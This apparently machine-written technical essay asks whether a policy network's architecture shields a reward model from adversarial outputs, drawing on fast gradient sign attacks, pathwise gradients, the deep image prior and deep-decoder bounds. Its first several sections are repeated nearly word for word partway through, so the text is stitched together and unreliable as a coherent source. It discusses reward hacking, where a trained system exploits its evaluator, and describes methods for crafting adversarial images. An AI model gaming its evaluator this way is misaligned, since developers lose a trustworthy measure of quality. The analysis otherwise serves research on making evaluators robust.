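# Does a policy network's architecture limit which adversarial outputs it can reach?

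## What is being claimed, and against which attacker?

Machine-learning developers often train one neural network on the scores that a second network gives to its outputs. The network being trained is the policy network, or the generator when its outputs are images. The scoring network is the evaluator. It may be a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output; a critic, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much future reward an action will bring; or a classifier, which assigns probabilities to a set of labels. For example, a text-to-image model can draw pictures for thousands of prompts while a reward model scores each one, and training adjusts the image model's weights to raise the scores. Developers use a learned evaluator because paying people to judge every picture would cost far too much.

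The evaluator learned to approximate human judgement from a finite set of examples. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), reward models fail systematically because the examples people have annotated do not cover everything a model in training may produce. The result is reward hacking, in which the evaluator's score rises while the intended quality stagnates or falls. *The Image as Its Own Reward* describes this in image generation, where higher scores stop corresponding to better images. An adversarial output is one that scores highly although it lacks the quality the score should measure.

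The word "adversarial" comes from research on attacks against classifiers, and training a policy on an evaluator's gradient looks much like such an attack. Both procedures compute which change would raise the score and then make it. But an attacker can change each pixel freely, whereas training changes a network's weights, and the pixels change only as a result. The protective claim is that this difference shields the evaluator, because the network's architecture keeps the dangerous outputs out of reach. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, is more pessimistic. It calls models that help train or check another system "helpers", and rates many plans for aligning AI as carrying a high risk that the main system exploits its helper, though it describes these ratings as subjective.

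### One image, one gradient step

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, to mean a slightly changed version of an input that the model handled correctly.

The simplest recipe for the narrow kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Backpropagation yields, for each pixel, the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel's value. The method keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

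x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ r(x))

Here x is the original image, r(x) is whatever the attacker wants to raise (for a classifier, say, the log-probability of a wrong label), and ∇ₓ r(x) is the list of its derivatives. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that would work. An iterated version takes several smaller steps and clips the result to keep within the same ε. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes the underlying task as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the image that the model most readily assigns to the attacker's chosen label, among all images whose largest pixel change is at most ε and whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

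An attack can succeed even when the limit ε on each pixel's change is very small. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set ε to 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, and the classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". They attribute this to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m. Changing every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. For a 256 by 256 colour image, n is 196,608, so with m at 0.01 and ε at 0.007 the score rises by about 13.8. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have equal size, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.03.

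An adversarial perturbation looks like static to a person, but the sign of each entry matches the sign of the corresponding entry in the evaluator's gradient. A generator that produces grainy pictures therefore poses little threat to its evaluator unless the grain has this particular pattern of signs.

### The same gradient, sent on to the weights

Training a policy by reinforcement learning is an instance of a more general problem, which Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) describe in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*. A function scores a random output whose distribution depends on parameters θ, and the problem is to find the gradient of the average score with respect to θ.

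The pathwise estimator is one way to obtain this gradient. It rewrites the random output as a function of θ and of noise whose distribution does not depend on θ. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) gives the common case, in which a normally distributed output with mean μ and standard deviation σ equals μ + σz, where z is standard normal noise. For a fixed z, the output varies smoothly with μ and σ. The chain rule then gives the pathwise gradient as the derivative of the evaluator's score with respect to the output, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the policy's weights.

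An image generator G(z; θ) has this form already, with z as its random input and θ as its weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, apply the idea to a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. They differentiate the reward of the finished picture back through those steps, and their objective is the average reward over prompts and noise samples. Leaving prompts aside, the two problems are:

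- Pixel-level attacker: maximise r(x) over the pixels x.
- Policy network: maximise the average of r(G(z; θ)), taken over z, over the weights θ.

Both use the evaluator's derivatives, so the training procedure has something close to what Gilmer and colleagues call whitebox access, meaning full knowledge of the model under attack. The analogy is looser for the many reinforcement-learning methods that use only the evaluator's numerical score, not its derivatives.

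The policy network's score is an average over the images it generates from different values of z, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The network therefore cannot outscore an unconstrained pixel-level attacker who finds the best image. It can match that attacker if some setting of its weights maps every z to that image. Otherwise, its task is harder than the attacker's because all its images share one set of weights, so an adjustment that helps for one z changes the images for others.

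Neither formula contains a term for quality, so a rising score may come from better pictures or from adversarial ones. An experiment on the protective claim therefore needs a measure of quality besides r. The claim also assumes that r is fixed. *The Image as Its Own Reward* proposes a method that updates the reward model and the generator in turn. Any protection gained that way comes from the retraining and would not show that the architecture protects anything.

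### Three premises

Spelled out, the protective claim needs all of the following:

1. The noise premise: what fools evaluators is mainly unstructured pixel patterns.
2. The reach premise: the policy network cannot produce such patterns, or finds them only late in training.
3. The harmlessness premise: what the network does produce on its way to a higher score leaves the evaluator's judgement sound.

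The noise premise has a reasonable basis. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports a proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples arise from features that help prediction but do not survive pixel-level changes. This would explain why an example built against one model often fools another, sometimes into the same wrong label, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent bugs. If evaluators rely on fine patterns that people do not notice, those patterns are a likely source of errors.

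But this evidence does not justify the word "mainly" in the noise premise. An attack that may alter each pixel by at most 0.007 can only return faint pixel patterns. Its success shows that such patterns fool evaluators, but not how many other things would. Attacks confined to smooth or realistic images address that question directly. Robot actions and text have no pixels, so the premise needs restating before anyone can test it for them.

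The reach premise is about the network, and its main empirical support is the deep image prior, the finding that an untrained convolutional generator fits natural images much faster than noise. The mathematics of the pathwise gradient is also relevant, since the network's derivatives determine which parts of the evaluator's gradient get through to the pixels. Experiments with larger networks, which can represent more outputs, are relevant too.

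I think people who find the argument persuasive tend to assume its harmlessness premise without defending it, even though that premise needs the most support.

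## What is being claimed, and against which attacker?

Developers of machine-learning systems often train one neural network on the scores that a second network gives its outputs. The network being trained is the policy network, or the generator when its outputs are images. The scoring network is the evaluator. It may be a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output; a critic, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much future reward an action will bring; or a classifier, which assigns probabilities to a set of labels. For instance, a text-to-image model can draw pictures for thousands of prompts while a reward model scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the image model's weights to raise the scores. Developers use a learned evaluator because paying people to judge every picture would cost far too much.

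The evaluator only approximates human judgement, which it learned from a finite set of examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) attributes systematic failures of reward models to human-annotated examples not covering everything a model in training may produce. The result is reward hacking, in which the evaluator's score rises while the intended quality stagnates or falls. In image generation, according to *The Image as Its Own Reward*, higher scores then stop corresponding to better images. An adversarial output is one that scores highly although it lacks the quality the score should measure.

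The word "adversarial" comes from research on attacks against classifiers, and training a policy on an evaluator's gradient looks much like such an attack. Both procedures compute which change would raise the score and then make it. However, an attacker can change each pixel freely, whereas training changes a network's weights, and the pixels change only as a result. The protective claim is that this difference keeps the evaluator safe because the network's architecture prevents it from producing the dangerous outputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, is more pessimistic. It rates many alignment plans as carrying a high risk that the main system exploits its "helper", a model that assists in aligning it, though it describes these ratings as subjective.

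### One image, one gradient step

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example broadly as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. In much of the literature, the term refers only to a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly.

The simplest recipe for the narrow kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Backpropagation yields, for each pixel, the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel's value. The method keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

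x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ r(x))

Here x is the original image, r(x) is whatever the attacker wants to raise (for a classifier, say, the log-probability of a wrong label), and ∇ₓ r(x) is the list of derivatives of r with respect to each pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. An iterated version takes several smaller steps and clips the result to keep within the same ε. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes the underlying task as an optimisation problem, which is to find the image that the model most readily assigns to the attacker's chosen label, among all images whose largest pixel change is at most ε and whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

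The limit can be very tight. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, and the classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". They attribute this to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m. Changing each pixel by ε, in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, raises the score by ε·m·n. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, n is 196,608, so with m at 0.01 and ε at 0.007 the score rises by about 13.8. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only ε·m·√n, or about 0.03, if all the weights have equal size, because its contributions mostly cancel.

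An adversarial perturbation looks like static to a person, but the sign of each entry matches the sign of the corresponding entry in the evaluator's gradient. A generator that produces grainy pictures therefore poses little threat to its evaluator unless the grain matches that pattern of signs.

### The same gradient, sent on to the weights

Training a policy is an instance of a more general problem, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes as finding the gradient of an average. A function scores a random output whose distribution depends on parameters θ, and the goal is to find how the average score changes with θ. The paper includes reinforcement learning as one example.

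The pathwise estimator is one way to obtain this gradient. It expresses the random output as a function of θ and noise whose distribution does not depend on θ. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) gives the common case, in which a normally distributed output with mean μ and standard deviation σ is written as μ + σz, where z is standard normal noise. For any given z, the output varies smoothly with μ and σ, so the chain rule applies. The pathwise gradient is the derivative of the evaluator's score with respect to the output, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the policy's weights.

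An image generator G(z; θ) has this form already, with z as its random input and θ as its weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, apply the idea to a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise over many steps. They differentiate the reward of the finished picture back through those steps, and their objective is the average reward over prompts and noise samples. Leaving prompts aside, the two problems are:

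- Pixel-level attacker: choose the pixels x to maximise r(x).
- Policy network: choose the weights θ to maximise the average of r(G(z; θ)) over z.

Both use the evaluator's derivatives, so the training procedure has something close to what Gilmer and colleagues call whitebox access, which means full knowledge of the model under attack. The analogy is looser for the many reinforcement-learning methods that use only the evaluator's numerical score.

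The policy network's score is an average over z, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so on score alone the network can never beat an unlimited pixel-level attacker who finds the best image. It can match that attacker if some setting of the weights maps every z to that image. Otherwise, the network is harder to optimize than a single image, because all its images share one set of weights and a change that helps for one z alters the images for the others.

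Neither formula contains a term for quality. A score may rise because the pictures are better or because they are adversarial, so an experiment on the protective claim needs some measure of quality besides r. The claim also takes r as fixed. *The Image as Its Own Reward* proposes updating the reward model and the generator in turn, but any protection this gave would come from the retraining and would not be evidence about the architecture.

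### Three premises

Spelled out, the protective claim needs all of the following:

1. The noise premise: what fools evaluators is mainly unstructured pixel patterns.
2. The reach premise: the policy network cannot produce such patterns, or finds them only late in training.
3. The harmlessness premise: what the network does produce on its way to a higher score does not fool the evaluator.

The noise premise has reasonable support. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports a proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples arise from features that help prediction but don't survive pixel-level changes. This would explain why an example built against one model often fools another, sometimes into giving the same wrong label, which would be unlikely if the errors came from unrelated bugs.

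But the word "mainly" goes beyond this evidence. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.007 can only find faint pixel patterns. Its success shows that such patterns fool evaluators, but not how many other kinds of image would. Attacks restricted to smooth or realistic images test that directly. Robot actions and text have no pixels, so the premise needs restating before anyone can test it there.

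The reach premise is about the network. Its main empirical support is the deep image prior, the finding that an untrained convolutional generator fits natural images much faster than it fits noise. Comparisons between small and large networks also bear on the premise, as does the mathematics of the pathwise gradient, because the network's derivatives determine which parts of the evaluator's gradient get through to the pixels.

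The harmlessness premise does not follow from the other two. Even if noise is the main weakness and the network cannot exploit it, smaller weaknesses remain, and an optimiser will exploit whichever of those it can. The most direct evidence for this comes from generators trained against an evaluator, including fine-tuned diffusion models.

### Out of range, or slow to find

Saying that a generator "cannot produce" an image can mean two things. The image may be outside the generator's range, which is the set of all outputs it can produce for some setting of the variables that the optimiser changes. No amount of training will produce such an image. Or the image may be in the range but not among the reachable outputs, which are those the optimiser gets to from a given start within a given number of steps. More steps or a higher learning rate may then be enough to produce it.

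It is easy to design an architecture that puts a hard limit on a network's outputs. For example, if a generator's last operation enlarges a 64 by 64 image to 256 by 256 by copying each pixel into a 4 by 4 block, all the pixels in a block have the same colour whatever the weights are. The generator therefore cannot produce fine static, which varies from pixel to pixel.

We can use the weighted sum to calculate how much this helps the evaluator in a simple case. If every weight has size 0.01, the signs vary independently from pixel to pixel, and the earlier layers can set each block freely, then the 16 weights in a block partly cancel. Their sum is on average about 3.1 times the size of one weight, instead of 16 times. With ε at 0.007, the best blockwise perturbation raises the score by about 2.7, compared with 13.8 for free pixels and 0.03 for random noise. The architecture removes fifteen-sixteenths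 of the attacker's degrees of freedom but only about four-fifths of the gain. Real evaluators are not weighted sums, and their derivatives at neighbouring pixels are not independent, so these figures are not estimates for any actual system. They do show that the reach premise can hold in its strictest form while the harmlessness premise fails.

Where no such limit exists, the claim depends on the search. The range of outputs a model can reach depends on what the optimiser changes. Clark and colleagues train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small low-rank matrices to them, whereas DOODL, a method they contrast with their own, changes only the initial noise. The same model therefore has a different range under each method. The strength of the search also matters. Someone who draws 10,000 pictures from an unmodified face generator and keeps the few that a face classifier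 scores highest has applied about 13 bits of selection pressure (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000), and would probably still get faces. Thousands of gradient steps on the weights are a much stronger search, and a result about sampling does not carry over to them.

The two readings also call for different precautions. A hard limit holds without monitoring, but slowness protects the evaluator only if somebody stops the training in time, so experiments on early stopping bear on the reach premise.

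### Which attacker is the comparison with?

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they may submit. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that no human could detect. A looser rule allows visible changes that preserve the content, as when a pirate crops the broadcast of a boxing match so that a copyright filter misses it. Other attackers create their own input. Some must make it look genuine to a human, some must include required content, such as a cat, and some may submit anything.

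Policy training belongs near the permissive end of this scale. The network does not have to preserve a given image, and the objective rewards a natural look only if the evaluator happens to do so or the developer adds a separate term. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's.

An attacker with unrestricted control of the pixels can make any image, so the images a generator can produce are always a subset of what this attacker can make. This is true whether the network has ten weights or ten billion, so it is no evidence of protection. The evaluator is safe only if the generator cannot produce any of the adversarial images.

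If the attacker is limited to small changes, neither set need contain the other. A generator can turn a grey sky orange, add a second dog to the picture or replace fur with brushstrokes, but an attacker limited to ε = 0.007 cannot. If an evaluator overrates orange skies, training can therefore exploit an error that the small-change attacker cannot. Attacks that work through visible structure, such as colour, texture or shape, are called feature-space attacks. Because of them, an evaluator could pass every test against small perturbations and still be exploitable by a policy trained on it.

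The distinction between range and reach applies to the attacker too. An unrestricted pixel-level attacker can produce the image with the orange sky, but one who starts from a photograph and follows the pixel gradient may never reach it, because static raises the score sooner. A generator that is slow to produce static may produce the orange sky first.

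## What do untrained image generators resist?

*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) demonstrated the effect of the same name by repairing damaged pictures with untrained generators. The generators fitted photographs faster than noise, which training could not explain because they had never processed a training image.

### Fitting one picture

The procedure starts with a random input z, which stays the same throughout. In most of the experiments z consists of 32 channels of uniform noise with the same height and width as the picture. The network also starts with random weights θ. Running it on z gives an image G(z; θ), and the loss is the squared distance between that image and a single target picture x₀:

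E(θ) = ‖G(z; θ) − x₀‖²

Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, gradient descent changes the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. Policy training uses a similar loop, but changes the weights to raise an evaluator's score rather than to copy a known picture.

The default network has two million weights, more than twice the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour image, but it fits some images much more slowly than others. Ulyanov and his co-authors tested it on a natural image, the same image with random noise added, the same image with its pixels randomly shuffled, and white noise. The error fell much faster for the natural image and its noisy copy than for the shuffled image and the white noise. The shuffled image is the most informative target because it differs from the natural image only in the arrangement of its pixels, so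 the arrangement must be what slows the fitting.

This difference in speed lets the network remove noise. If it is trained to reproduce a noisy photograph and training stops partway, its output contains most of the photograph and little of the noise. On nine colour images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 25, Ulyanov and colleagues reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 29.22 dB after 1,800 steps. PSNR measures error against the clean picture on a logarithmic scale, and 10 dB more means a tenth of the squared error. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the noisy inputs would have a PSNR of about 20.2 dB, so the squared error fell roughly eightfold. The colour version of BM3D, a standard hand-designed denoiser, reached 31.42 dB.

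Ulyanov and his co-authors wrote that "almost any image can be fitted", and they did not claim that noise was beyond the network. They said that the architecture affects how gradient descent searches among the solutions. In their JPEG example, the target was a compressed picture with the usual halos and blocky edges. After 2,400 steps the network had recovered most of the picture without these artefacts, but by 50,000 steps it had overfitted and reproduced them too. The generator was therefore always capable of producing the artefacts, but gradient descent did not reach them while the number of steps was small.

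The user therefore has to know when to stop the fitting. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) ran the same denoising task ten times per image. Plain gradient descent averaged 28.08 dB when stopped at 500 steps. Adding fresh noise to the input at every step and stopping at 1,800 raised the average to 28.81 dB, a little below the original result of 29.22 dB. They chose these stopping points by hand to give nearly the best reconstruction, which requires the clean image, and they acknowledged that this is impossible in practice. When they let gradient descent continue, it fitted the noise completely, even with a penalty on large weights.

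Changing the optimiser turned a temporary delay in fitting noise into resistance that lasted for the whole run. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every weight update and averages the images that the network produces after a warm-up period. With this method, the distance to the noisy target levelled off near the true noise level, and the averaged image reached 30.81 dB without early stopping. The architecture was the same in both cases, so I would credit the resistance to the combination of architecture and optimiser.

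### Why smooth structure comes first

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020) give the most detailed explanation in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*. They begin with a simple generator whose output is a matrix J multiplied by a list of weights c. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the remaining error by I − ηJJᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.

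Any image can be written as a sum of certain basic patterns, the left singular vectors of J. Each pattern has its own number σ, its singular value, which measures how far the output moves along that pattern when the weights move by one unit in the most effective direction. After τ steps, the error along a pattern equals its initial error multiplied by

(1 − ησ²)^τ

Suppose ησ² is 0.1 for a gentle change in brightness across the picture and 0.0001 for a fine speckle. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the error in the brightness pattern remains, compared with 99.5% for the speckle. The speckle's remaining error falls below 1% after 50,000 steps. σ is only about 32 times larger for the brightness pattern, but the formula uses σ², so the speckle takes about a thousand times as many steps.

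A real generator is nonlinear, so J is replaced by a Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every weight, which changes during training. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi prove that this change has little effect in a sufficiently wide two-layer generator with a fixed convolutional filter. The generator's patterns remain approximately sine and cosine waves, and the value of σ for each wave depends only on the filter. The usual interpolation filters give large values to a few low-frequency waves and very small values to the high-frequency ones. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies. The network therefore fits most of the photograph by the time it has fitted only the low-frequency part of the noise.

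They also derive how well early stopping can work. If the clean signal is a combination of the p lowest-frequency waves out of n, the squared error after early stopping is at most

c · (p/n) · ς²

where ς² is the expected total energy of the noise and c is a constant. If p is a twentieth of n, then up to this constant only a twentieth of the noise energy gets through. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The right stopping time depends on p, however, so it depends on how smooth the clean signal is.

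The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. The number of channels must be at least a constant times n/ε⁸, where ε is the allowed error. For ε = 0.1, that is the constant times 100 million n. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi therefore examined a four-layer network with 32 times as many weights as outputs. After 3,500 steps, the patterns with the largest σ still resembled low-frequency waves. The patterns with small σ contained higher frequencies but didn't look like pure waves. So the ordering from low to high frequency seems to hold for more ordinary networks, although the exact formula may not.

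Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, measured the ordering directly, using a one-dimensional signal made of two sine waves with frequencies of 5 and 50. A ten-layer convolutional network fitted the slower wave in 45 iterations and the faster one in 151. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, the errors for both waves fell at the same rate, whatever the network's width or depth. These fully connected networks were also poor at denoising images. The better of two scored 20.54 dB at its best step, compared with 27.47 dB for the convolutional network. A network that maps each pixel's coordinates to its colour scored 27.58 dB, so convolution is not the only source of the bias.

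Convolutional generators can fit noise before they fit the fine detail in a photograph. Chakrabarty and Maji added slowly varying noise to two highly detailed photographs. After 20 iterations, the output contained the noise but not the fine detail, and after 500 it contained both. The clean photograph did not appear at any point in between. Generators can also be slow to fit a highly regular image. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's network fitted a checkerboard of alternating 1 and 0 pixels as slowly as random noise.

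Frequency therefore predicts these results better than naturalness does. This is a problem for an evaluator that overrates orange skies, because this kind of generator can produce broad patches of colour early in training.

### Which part of the architecture matters?

Only some convolutional networks are slow to fit noise. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi compared four closely related five-layer designs. Two used fixed interpolation filters to combine neighbouring pixels, so training changed only how the network mixed its channels at each pixel. In the other two, training changed the filters as well. One of these was essentially the generator of DCGAN, a well-known early image-generating network. They trained each design to fit a standard medical test image and to fit noise, using three sizes with 1, 4 and 16 times as many weights as output values.

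With fixed filters, the network fit the test image well in less than a tenth of the iterations it needed to fit the noise. The gap was smaller with trainable filters and essentially disappeared in heavily overparameterized networks. Most image generators enlarge their internal images by interpolation, which amounts to a convolution with a fixed filter. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi attribute the deep image prior mainly to this fixed convolution.

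Chakrabarty and Maji found something similar when they varied the size of their convolutional network. Adding layers increased the delay between fitting the slow wave and fitting the fast one, while adding channels reduced it. With 1,280 channels per layer, the network generally fitted the fast wave first. The theorem on low frequencies also assumes an extremely wide network, so width alone cannot explain this result. However, the theorem's filter is fixed, whereas their network could learn its own.

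Trainable filters do not always remove the effect. The original two-million-weight network combines them with upsampling layers, and it was clearly slow to fit noise. But these results show that a convolutional generator will not necessarily have this delay, so it would have to be measured for the particular network.

All of these experiments begin with random weights, whereas developers who train an image model on an evaluator's score usually begin with a model that has already learned to generate images. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that the weights had to move much further from their random starting values to fit noise than to fit an image. A pretrained model's weights are already far from random, and the model can generate fine textures such as fur, grass and film grain. I know of no reason to expect the same delay when training starts from a pretrained model, and the fitting experiments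 do not test for it.

### Generators that cannot fit noise

The networks discussed so far are slow to produce noise, but a network with too few weights cannot produce most noise at all. In *Deep Decoder*, Heckel and Hand (2018) built such a generator with 25,536 or 100,224 weights, about 3% or 13% of the 786,432 values in the image. Each layer mixes the channels at every pixel, enlarges the result with a fixed filter, sets negative values to zero and normalises each channel.

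Heckel and Hand fitted the deep decoder and the deep image prior to a photograph and, separately, to pure noise. Both networks eventually fitted the photograph well. The deep image prior eventually fitted the noise well too, but the deep decoder fitted only some of it, even after many iterations. On a noisy photograph, the deep decoder's error was lowest at around 5,000 iterations and slightly higher at 50,000, so early stopping still helped a little.

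They also prove a lower bound for a one-layer version with k channels, n₀ input positions and n output pixels. If η is now a random Gaussian noise image, then with high probability every setting of the weights C satisfies

‖G(C) − η‖² ≥ ‖η‖² · (1 − 20 · k² · log(n₀) / n)

The left side is the part of the noise that the network fails to reproduce. The proof works by counting dimensions. Each hidden unit is either active or at zero, and for any combination of active units, the output lies in a subspace of at most k² dimensions. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so a k²-dimensional subspace contains on average only a fraction k²/n of the noise's energy. Many combinations of active units are possible, and the factor log(n₀) allows for the network using the one that fits the noise best.

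The bound applies only when k² · log(n₀)/n is at most 1/32. At that value, it guarantees that at least 37.5% of the noise energy remains unfitted. With the deep decoder's usual 16 by 16 input and a greyscale output of 512 by 512 pixels, the condition allows at most 38 channels, but the default networks have 64 or 128. Heckel and Hand expect a similar bound to hold for several layers, based on simulations and preliminary analysis. For the networks they used, the evidence for a limit on fitting noise is mainly experimental.

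The proof makes no assumption about the upsampling filter, so a small network without upsampling would be just as unable to fit most noise. But Heckel and Hand point out that such a network could fit a photograph no better than a shuffled copy of it. The small number of weights limits how many images a generator can produce, and the upsampling makes those images smooth.

The limit also excludes some legitimate detail. With 128 channels, the deep decoder denoised a portrait of an astronaut to 29.8 dB, compared with 26.1 dB for the deep image prior. On a picture of a zebra, it reached only 22.5 dB, compared with 21.3 dB for the noisy picture and 24.8 dB for the deep image prior. A developer who wanted this kind of protection in an image model would presumably have to accept losing some detail, such as stripes and fur.

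A more recent design tries to reduce this cost. In July 2026, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Pooling-Based Context Modeling for Convolution-Free Deep Image Prior*, presented Pool-DIP, which also has no trainable spatial filters. It subtracts from each pixel the average of its neighbourhood, at two neighbourhood sizes, and learns how to combine the differences. This emphasises edges without adding many weights. They compared it with several other untrained networks on a set of nine test images, including ConvDecoder, a version of the deep decoder with trainable 3 by 3 filters:

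| Network | Weights | PSNR at best step | PSNR at a fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 2.30 million | 30.21 dB | 29.59 dB (3,000 steps) |
| ConvDecoder | 0.89 million | 30.03 dB | 26.80 dB (3,000 steps) |
| Deep decoder | 0.10 million | 28.73 dB | 27.67 dB (3,000 steps) |
| Pool-DIP | 0.23 million | 30.55 dB | 29.81 dB (1,000 steps) |

The number of weights alone does not determine robustness, since ConvDecoder has fewer than half as many weights as the deep image prior, yet its score at the fixed step falls much further below its best. Kim and Lee say that the added convolutions make ConvDecoder more susceptible to fitting noise than the deep decoder, which agrees with the earlier comparison of fixed and trainable filters. They also tracked the reconstruction error on one photograph during training. The share of the error at high frequencies kept rising in later iterations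 for the deep image prior but stayed fairly stable for Pool-DIP.

Kim and Lee prove a lower bound with the same form and constant as Heckel and Hand's. Their proof covers a simplified network with one decoder block, one pooling module and one output channel, whereas the network in their experiments has four encoder and four decoder blocks. I would therefore treat the theorem as an explanation of why the design should be robust, not as a guarantee about the full model.

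### An adversarial pattern is not random noise

Both lower bounds and the denoising theorem assume random noise that is independent of the network. An adversarial pattern, by contrast, is chosen by an optimiser for its effect on an evaluator. When the optimiser adjusts a generator's weights, it also chooses from patterns that the generator can easily produce. The theorems show that a small generator cannot reproduce most of a typical noise image, but they do not rule out a harmful pattern among the images it can produce.

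Untrained networks are slow to reproduce at least some adversarial perturbations, as they are with random noise. *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (2022) describes a defence that fits an untrained network to an attacked image. The network recovers the main contours before the perturbation, so the defence stops fitting early and passes the cleaner reconstruction to the classifier. *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (2020) reports the same order for fake images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method. The perturbation becomes more apparent as the output gains detail.

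But in both cases a pixel-level attacker had made the pattern beforehand, without regard to what a generator could draw, and the network had to copy it. A policy network can succeed with any pattern that raises the score. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) describes an attack that uses this freedom to create adversarial images through an untrained network, with less high-frequency noise than usual.

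A generator's architecture can limit the two tasks to very different degrees. The generator that copies each pixel into a 4 by 4 block can fit, on average, only a sixteenth of the energy of a random noise image, however long it trains. But it preserved about a fifth of the attacker's gain in the weighted-sum example.

A perturbation about five times as large would make up the difference, and policy training has no limit ε on perturbation size. For a real evaluator, the fraction that survives depends on how much of the evaluator's gradient lies in patterns the generator can produce. Experiments on fitting noise cannot measure this because they do not involve an evaluator.

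## What happens to an evaluator's gradient on its way through the network?

The chain rule determines how much of an evaluator's gradient reaches the pixels. Each training step first turns a desired change in the picture into a change in the weights, and the new weights produce a new picture. If the weights have little influence on some pattern, both of these stages weaken it.

### One training step

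Take a single picture x = G(z; θ) with z held fixed. Let g be the evaluator's gradient at that picture, with one entry per pixel value, and let J again be the Jacobian, the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the weights. The pathwise gradient is then Jᵀg. A step of gradient ascent with step size η changes the weights by ηJᵀg, and if the step is small, the picture changes by J times that amount. An attacker who follows the plain pixel gradient skips this detour:

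- Policy network: Δx ≈ ηJJᵀg
- Pixel-level attacker: Δx = ηg

The only difference is the matrix JJᵀ. As in the fitting experiments, we can split any image into patterns, the left singular vectors of J, each with its own singular value σ. JJᵀ multiplies the part of g along each pattern by σ². One factor of σ comes from Jᵀ, because when σ is small, the weights barely affect the pattern and it contributes little to their gradient. The other comes from J, because the resulting change in the weights then has little effect on the pattern.

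To first order, the step raises the score by η times the sum of σ²·(gᵢ)², where gᵢ is the evaluator's slope along pattern i. The network changes which patterns supply the increase, but no term in the sum is negative, so the score still rises unless σ is zero for every pattern in g.

If a separate weight sets the value of each block in the earlier generator, which copies each pixel into a 4 by 4 block, then Jᵀ adds up the evaluator's 16 derivatives in each block, and J copies the sum to all 16 pixels. σ² is therefore 16 for a pattern that is uniform within each block and zero for any pattern whose values sum to zero within every block.

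In ordinary generators, σ usually declines as frequency rises but does not reach zero. Upsampling layers are one cause, and Chakrabarty and Maji give a formula for their effect. When a layer enlarges an image L times by copying pixels, it multiplies a wave of frequency k by sin(πLk)/(πLk). Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, multiplies the wave by the square of that factor, so its response falls off roughly as 1/k². If the rest of the network had the same gain at every frequency, σ² would then fall off roughly as 1/k⁴, and doubling the frequency would divide it by about 16.

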